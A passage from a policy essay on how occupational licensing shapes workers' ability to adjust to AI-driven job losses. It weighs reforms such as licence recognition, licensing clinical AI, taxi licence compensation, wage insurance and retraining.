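Research on robots also suggests that a worker's prospects depend on what happens in other jobs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Think Your Job Is Safe From Robots?* describes a study in which automation reduced the pay people could expect over their careers, even in industries that automated little.

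Fan's main model does not include licences. Workers choose the occupation that pays them best, given how productive they would be in it. But many of the occupations in the data required licences between 1980 and 2000. Licensing rules may therefore explain some of the difficulty of moving from office work to other work, though Fan's estimates cannot show how much.

### An analyst who needs a new occupation

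Suppose a data analyst with a degree loses an $80,000 job and can immediately get other office work for $55,000. She is considering three occupations whose hands-on or classroom work AI is less able to take over. All three require a licence in most of the United States.

An accelerated nursing degree for college graduates typically takes 12 to 18 months. They must then pass a national exam, which costs $200, and pay a state fee. A teaching certificate often takes about a year of further study, plus exams, although many states let graduates teach while they train. Electricians usually serve an apprenticeship of four or five years, with pay that starts low and rises.

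The table uses training times of 18 months for nursing, one year for teaching and four years for electrical work. Tuition of $45,000 for nursing, $15,000 for teaching and $2,000 for the electrical apprentice's classes is an assumption, as is the apprentice's average pay of $42,000. The last two columns show how much more than $55,000 the new job would have to pay to cover the cost by retirement, discounting future years at 5%.

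| New occupation | Exam and licence fees | Total cost, including missed pay | Extra pay needed, 30 years from retirement | Extra pay needed, 10 years from retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | about $350 | $128,000 | $8,500 a year | $18,800 a year |
| Teacher | about $400 | $70,000 | $4,600 a year | $9,900 a year |
| Electrician | about $200 | $54,000 | $3,800 a year | $10,700 a year |

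Fees make up less than 1% of the cost in every case, so abolishing them would hardly help a displaced worker. Time is the main obstacle, especially for older workers. Moving into nursing may well pay enough extra to be worthwhile at 35, but it is a much harder choice at 55.

The licence causes only part of this cost, however. She would have to learn nursing before a hospital could safely employ her, whatever the law required, and an electrician in a state that doesn't license the trade still has to learn to wire a house. The licence traps her only to the extent that it requires more training than she needs or prevents her from earning while she learns. Teaching is the clearest case of this among the three, since New York's certified and uncertified teachers had similar effects on pupils' test scores. Letting her teach while she trained would remove most of the $55,000 in missed pay.

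She could also look for a job that needs no licence, such as management, which Fan suggests because it is less exposed to AI than data analysis. She would still have to find an employer to hire her as a manager. Licensing may affect her even if she stays in unlicensed work, because it appears to reduce pay and employment in unlicensed jobs that use similar skills, according to research published by the Cato Institute.

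### Does lighter licensing offset the harm from automation?

Critics of licensing often argue that removing licences would let displaced workers recover faster. An article by the R Street Institute, which favours deregulation, reports that reducing licensing requirements can offset more than 90% of automation's harm to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. The article does not name the economists behind this estimate, but its description matches a working paper by Vincent Geloso, Alicia Plemmons and Pradyot Sharma. Geloso's summary in The Daily Economy, *Regulatory Burden Falls Hardest on the Poor*, gives a lower range of 49% to 85%.

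The study covers about 600 commuting zones, areas where people tend to both live and work. For each zone, it combines a measure of exposure to industrial robots with data comparing the adult incomes of people born there in the 1980s to their parents' incomes. It then tests whether robots did less harm to children's prospects in states with lighter licensing.

As an invented example, suppose heavy exposure to robots lowered poor children's eventual national income rank by 4 percentiles in strictly licensed states. An offset of 49% to 85% would then mean a fall of about 0.6 to 2 percentiles in lightly licensed states.

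The mechanism is plausible because a redundant factory worker who cannot afford a barber's or contractor's licence may stay in worse-paid work, leaving less money for the family. But the study compares places, so it cannot show that any particular worker lost a job to a robot and then failed to get a licence. It also measures children's incomes, which depend on schools, neighbourhoods and family life as well as their parents' next jobs.

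The evidence is weaker than the number of zones makes it look, because states set most licensing rules, so the 600 zones provide only about 50 sets of rules to compare. States with few licences may also have weaker unions, lower taxes or different industries. Geloso imagines one island with strict licensing, high minimum wages, powerful unions and high taxes, and another with none of them. If these policies also go together in real states, it is hard to tell which of them made the difference.

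R Street claims more than a comparison of lightly and strictly licensed states can support. The comparison does not show what would happen if a strict state repealed its rules, since the people already affected would not immediately recover. R Street acknowledges that the research concerns robots, but argues that the mechanism is the same for AI. That is doubtful for the analyst, who faces much longer training than many of the low-paid licensed jobs require.

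Other research points in the same direction. *The effects of growth in occupational licensing on intergenerational mobility* (Meehan, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) found that faster growth in the licensing of low-income occupations was associated with 1.6% to 6.2% less upward mobility in American counties. It also compared places, and a stronger design would follow families. *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change* (Heyman and Olsson, 2022) does this with Swedish registers, linking parents whose jobs were exposed to robots in the 1990s to their children's outcomes up to 30 years later. Adding each parent's licence and later occupations to such data would show whether licensing kept parents from moving into other work.

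### Which exposed workers could adapt least

The analyst in the example has a degree and perhaps some savings to live on while she trains, but many people whose work is equally exposed to AI have neither. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) ranks 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Its index gives equal weight to savings, the similarity of a worker's skills to those used in other jobs, the density of the local labour market and the share of workers aged 55 or over. The similarity measure gives more weight to occupations that are large or growing.

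Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026), a Brookings Institution report by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues. Another 6.1 million of these exposed workers, 4.2% of all workers in the study, are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and 86% are women. Their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois.

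| Occupation | Workers | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 50% | 99 |
| Legal secretaries | 155,000 | 75% | 37 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53% | 24 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Property appraisers and assessors | 59,000 | 50% | 15 |
| Other secretaries, except executive ones | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |

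The financial analysts' score is probably too optimistic because the index counts jobs with similar skills as opportunities even if AI can do those jobs too, the problem Fan describes. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works best when one occupation loses jobs and related ones do not, because it draws on research into isolated layoffs. Scores for whole occupations also hide differences between individuals. For example, a 30-year-old analyst in New York has better prospects than a 58-year-old in a small town.

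The index also leaves out licences. A medical secretary may have skills useful in nursing, but she cannot work as a nurse without a qualification. Savings therefore matter more than their equal weight in the index suggests, because a secretary who cannot go a year without pay cannot take a full-time course, even if nursing would repay the cost several times over. She could become a nursing assistant after much shorter training (the federal minimum is 75 hours), but nursing assistants usually earn far less than registered nurses.

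A licence does not guarantee an easy move either. Every state licenses insurance agents and property appraisers, yet both are near the bottom of the ranking. Their licences may have protected them from layoffs in a recession, but an appraiser's licence is of little use in another occupation if software starts valuing houses.

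## Proposals for sharing the costs

An appraiser who loses work to software might want an easier route into another licensed occupation, a rule that a person must check the software's valuations, compensation for the licence, or help while moving to other work. Each proposal has supporters, and people's preferences depend partly on what they think licences are for. People who think licences mainly protect incumbents want fewer of them, while those who think licences protect clients would rather extend them to AI. Others hope that AI will open up expert work, and they want nurses and paralegals to be allowed to do more. If professionals will lose their pay advantage regardless of the law, the main question is who should receive help.

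### Loosening or replacing licences

In a 2026 article on AI, the R Street Institute argues that removing barriers to work would help displaced workers more than retraining schemes or income redistribution. It wants states to reform licences, or ideally abolish them, and let private certifiers compete to vouch for quality. Edward Timmons and Clay Routledge of the Archbridge Institute, a think tank that campaigns for licensing reform, say that anxiety about AI makes people look for security in regulation, which would strengthen the barriers that stop them from adapting.

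In the earlier example of a licensed occupation, the licence cost $20,000 a year and pay was $120,000. If the state abolished the licence, pay would fall to $110,000. Each year, clients would gain $850m and the 80,000 practitioners who had already paid for their training would lose $800m. The larger gain would come later, as new entrants stopped paying for training. The example assumes that the training adds nothing of value to clients.

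Certificates would let clients who value training pay for it. One objection is that they do not protect clients who fail to look for them, or bystanders such as the neighbours of a badly wired house. R Street replies that clients can now learn from online reviews much of what they once could not find out. Reviews work for hairdressers, but a mistake in a will may go unnoticed until the client has died. Private certifiers are also paid by the people they certify, which gives them a reason to be lenient, although lenient certifiers may lose their reputation.

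R Street's paper on jobs that need some training but no degree proposes a milder reform, limiting licensing requirements to what health and safety justify. For example, California requires barbers to complete 1,000 hours of training, but only 200 of them cover health or safety. Shorter courses could help displaced workers considerably, because research that R Street cites found that licensing deters twice as many entrants when the licence takes a month or more to earn. But they would do little for an analyst who wants to become a nurse, since she would need most of the training anyway.

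Universal recognition, under which a state accepts licences from other states without making people qualify again, is a smaller reform still, but it has the best evidence. More than half of American states had adopted it by July 2024, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center (2024). Bae and Timmons (2023), in *Now You Can Take It with You*, compared licensed and unlicensed people before and after states adopted it. Employment among licensed people rose by about one percentage point relative to unlicensed people. Among people whose licences had been hard to transfer, migration into the reforming states rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 48%, which implies an increase from about 1.6% to 2.4%.

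Incumbents may bear some of the cost, since Bae and Timmons also found some evidence that licensed workers' hourly pay fell. In Indiana, landscape architects, estate agents and plumbers raised concerns about recognition with a legislative committee, according to the Archbridge Institute. A brief for the Cato Institute responds to concerns about quality by noting that the people who benefit are experienced practitioners, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement of their work. Archbridge also argues that haircuts are no better in Iowa, which requires 2,100 hours of training for barbers, than in New York, which requires fewer than 300. Timmons campaigns for the policy he studied, though the finding on pay does not help his case.

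Recognition of licences across states helps only people who already have a licence. It could let a therapist follow her clients to another state, but it would not help an office worker without a licence.

### Changing who or what may do reserved work

Letting nurse practitioners, dental hygienists or paralegals do more would lower prices for clients and give entrants a shorter route into expert work. R Street cites research that associated limits on what hygienists may do with a 12% higher cost of basic dental care. Doctors, dentists and lawyers would lose some routine work, although specialist doctors have prospered alongside nurse practitioners. States have tested wider roles for nurse practitioners for decades, so there is more evidence on them than on AI working independently.

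Some lawmakers and researchers would let AI do work reserved for licensed professionals. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would allow AI to prescribe medicines without a person's approval. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) call this premature in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* and suggest licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but a language model can attempt almost any of those tasks.

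Under the proposal, a developer would obtain a licence for its model, and the licensing authority would set the model's scope of practice. The Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation says the model would have to meet minimum performance standards within that scope. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, says special boards would handle complaints and could put a model on probation, demand changes or revoke its licence. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for higher-risk work, and developers for low-risk work that the AI did more independently. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed the approach, particularly for AI that sets its own goals and acts without supervision.

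An editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment" but warns that it would be hard to decide who is responsible for a model and to find regulators with enough expertise. A licence for AI could also become a new barrier to entry, because large developers could pay for the tests more easily than small ones, and doctors on the boards would be judging a competitor.

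The two sides also disagree about what evidence would show that AI is safe. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should not replace doctors' decisions. If the College means this literally, no test result could change its position. Supporters of licensing would accept good test scores followed by a clean record in use. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA article republished by the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, rejects the assumption that a doctor using AI will always be better than AI alone. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to one or the other and comparing their health. But a generative model can change daily (Stanford Medicine, 2025), so a tool may have changed by the time its trial ends.

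Repeated checks could provide some of the missing evidence. If reviewers found no serious errors in 3,000 randomly chosen prescription renewals, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. At two minutes each, the checks would take 100 hours, so a regulator could require them after every major update. Reviewers would also need doctors' error rate on the same task for comparison, and would still miss harm that took months to appear.

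### Paying people whose licences lose value

Taxi licences are the clearest case in which governments have compensated incumbents.

| Place | Earlier price of a licence | What owners could receive | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, Australia | A$495,000 (2011) | A$100,000 for the first licence and A$50,000 each for up to three more | Passengers, about A$1 a trip |
| Sydney, Australia | A$367,000 (2014) | A$150,000 each for up to six licences | Passengers, A$1.20 a trip before tax until the end of 2030 |
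| New York | More than $1m (2014) | A $30,000 grant, with the remaining debt cut to at most $170,000 | Mainly lenders, with help from the city |

In Victoria, the government removed the cap on taxi numbers and later cancelled the old licences. Someone with a single licence received compensation of about a fifth of its 2011 price. New licences cost A$52.90, according to a motion in the Parliament of Victoria, and replaced a system with annual fees of up to A$23,000. The number of taxi licences roughly doubled, from about 5,600 in late 2016 to 11,807 in January 2019. Passengers paid for the compensation through a levy but gained a wider choice of drivers.

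Victoria also set up a fund for owners in severe hardship. The Victorian Ombudsman's *Investigation into the administration of the Fairness Fund* (2018) reports that officials forecast 150 applications, received 1,247 and made the last decisions a year after applications closed. One woman returned to work during a seven-month wait and sometimes had to leave her husband, who had Parkinson's disease, alone at home. The checks took longer partly because officials suspected applicants of hiding assets. Targeting money at the neediest was therefore slow, though more precise than the simpler flat payments.

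New South Wales first offered A$20,000 a licence, according to Startup Daily. By 2022, when it offered A$150,000, Sydney licences were selling for about A$30,000, The New Daily (2022) reported. Anyone who had bought at that price and qualified for the payment would have received five times what they paid. South Australia's newer scheme reduces the risk of such windfalls. The South Australian Government's *Metropolitan taxi licence cancellation payments* sets a payment of A$10,000 for each licence and another A$190,000 for one licence per holder. With some exceptions, such as transfers within a family, the larger sum goes only to people who obtained the licence before ride-hailing became legal there in 2016. The state is paying it over several years, as levy revenue comes in.

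New York instead reduced the owners' debts. The drivers the plan was meant to help owed an average of $550,000, according to PBS's *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers* (2022). Participating lenders wrote off everything above $200,000, and the city paid $30,000 towards each loan and guaranteed the rest. Repaying $170,000 over 25 years at 7% costs about $1,200 a month, compared with about $3,900 for $550,000 on the same terms. When the programme closed in August 2025, 2,082 owners had obtained $476m of relief, or about $229,000 each, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission.

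*'I Don't See No Future'* (Schisgall, 2024) reports that the programme had used about $100m of public money by 2024. It still left out 250 to 400 drivers, by their union's estimate, because their lenders refused to take part and the city could not force them to.

The main argument for such payments is that people trained, or borrowed to buy a licence, under rules the state made. A second, practical argument is that workers without insurance against lost earnings have good reason to oppose changes that benefit most other people. Long-serving workers who lose their jobs typically earn 15% to 25% less each year for the rest of their careers, according to The Hamilton Project (2023).

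One objection to compensation is that it may reward people for having kept others out. Most taxi licence holders in Victoria did not drive a taxi, and could lease out a Melbourne licence for about A$30,000 a year. People who sold at the peak kept their profits, while passengers paid to compensate the buyers. Some workers may also have earned more because others avoided a threatened occupation, so compensation would pay them twice for the same risk. If people come to expect compensation, more of them will enter occupations that are likely to disappear.

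One compromise would be to compensate professionals for training costs they have not yet recovered, but not for rent. The lawyer in the earlier example needed $35,000 a year to repay the cost of training. At 5% interest, the payment would be about $270,000 for a lawyer ten years from retirement and $570,000 for one who had just qualified. An optician whom the law had exempted from training would receive nothing. The payments would cost $5.7bn for every 10,000 newly qualified lawyers. A formula that is right on average would also overpay some people and underpay others, as IZA World of Labor notes about severance pay.

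The case for compensation is stronger when the government removes the protection, as in Victoria, than when clients find a substitute. A state that licensed AI to prescribe medicines would be closer to the Victorian case. If people asked a chatbot instead of a doctor, the law would not have changed, and it would be harder to argue that the state owed doctors compensation.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when a new job pays less than the one they lost. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied an American programme for people who lost jobs because of foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference for up to two years instead of taking compulsory training. Someone who moved from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $5,000 a year. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could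 not pay more than $50,000.

The programme was not a randomised trial, but its age limit allowed a good comparison between people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Hyman and colleagues made this comparison using records on 76,500 workers. Because disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, they subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same age groups among workers whose firms had applied for the trade programme and been refused.

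Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned about $68,600 on average. Eligible workers were out of work for about three months less at first, and their new jobs were no worse. Extra tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits more than covered the cost. Even so, the programme ended in 2022 with the rest of the trade scheme.

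Earlier wage insurance programmes in Canada and Germany had weaker results, partly because Canadians had to find full-time work within 26 weeks and Germans had to apply before starting the new job. The American programme covered fewer than 0.3% of new claimants for unemployment benefit. *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) acknowledges that employers might offer lower wages if many job applicants had a subsidy.

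According to The Hill, the think tank Third Way wants federal wage insurance for people displaced by AI. The old programme's limits would exclude many of them. The analyst who went from $80,000 to $55,000 would receive nothing, because her new job pays more than $50,000. Without the limits, she would get $12,500 a year. The old programme also did not move people into growing industries, so wage insurance would reduce her loss without making her next job safer. It would not help graduates who never found a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

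### Retraining and supervised places

The record of retraining in the United States is mixed. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million records from the main federal programme for 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% of participants received any training, while the others mostly got help finding a job. Afterwards 45% returned to the same industry, and few moved into less routine work. Apprenticeships had the best results, but apprentices may differ from other participants, and the study had no control group.

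*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. It compares trainees with similar people who received only help with their job search. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved to less exposed work. The two studies are compatible because this one isolates participants who trained, while the other covers all participants. But people who choose to train may be more determined, which would inflate the estimated gains. Many of the exposed trainees had been customer service staff, cashiers or clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), so the result may not apply to lawyers.

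Federal training vouchers cost about $500m a year for 200,000 people, or $2,500 each, but becoming a nurse would cost the analyst $128,000, most of it in missed pay. To help with such costs, Senator Brian Schatz plans a bill that would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining with a living stipend and health benefits, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). A House bill would also tax large AI companies, at a rate that rises with unemployment, but would spend the money on jobs in areas such as construction and child care, according to Fortune (2026). AI companies would probably pass some of either tax on to clients through higher prices. Most of the bills on AI and jobs introduced in Congress in the year to March 2026 are more modest and focus on data and training pilots, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*.

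These measures do little for a law graduate who needs a traineeship. In the earlier example, AI reduced the value of a trainee's work by $40,000 a year. Paying firms that amount for each of 10,000 places would cost $400m a year, less than the federal government spends on vouchers. Some of the money would go to firms that would have hired trainees anyway. A levy on every firm in the profession, paid out to those that train, would also make firms that poach newly qualified staff share the cost. The federal government already supports hospital residencies, but medical trainees still have plenty of work. No trial has tested whether such support would preserve junior posts that software makes unprofitable.

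The table shows the likely effect of each proposal on the four groups.

| Proposal | Incumbents | Entrants | Displaced workers | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace licences with certificates | Lose pay and the value of past training | Gain cheaper entry | Gain if the new work needs little training | Pay less, but risk more where they cannot judge quality |
| Recognise other states' licences | Can move more easily, but may earn slightly less | Can take a licence to another state later | Gain only if already licensed | Have more practitioners to choose from |
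| Widen scope of practice | Doctors and lawyers lose routine work, nurses and paralegals gain it | Gain a shorter route to expert work | Gain if they can afford the shorter training | Probably pay less |
| License AI for reserved acts | Lose routine work, may keep supervision | May find fewer junior posts | Gain nothing directly | Probably pay less, with risks that depend on testing |
| Compensate licence holders | Recover part of their loss | Gain if entry opens in return | Gain only if they held a licence | Often pay through levies |
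| Wage insurance | Gain only if they lose their jobs | Gain nothing without a previous wage | Return to work sooner and recover part of lost pay | Little direct effect |
| Retraining with a stipend | Face more competitors | Face more competitors | Gain if the stipend lasts as long as the training | May pay more for AI, but gain more practitioners |
| Fund supervised training places | Firms get cheaper trainees, or pay a levy | Gain a way to qualify | Gain if they already have the required degree | Keep a supply of future experts |
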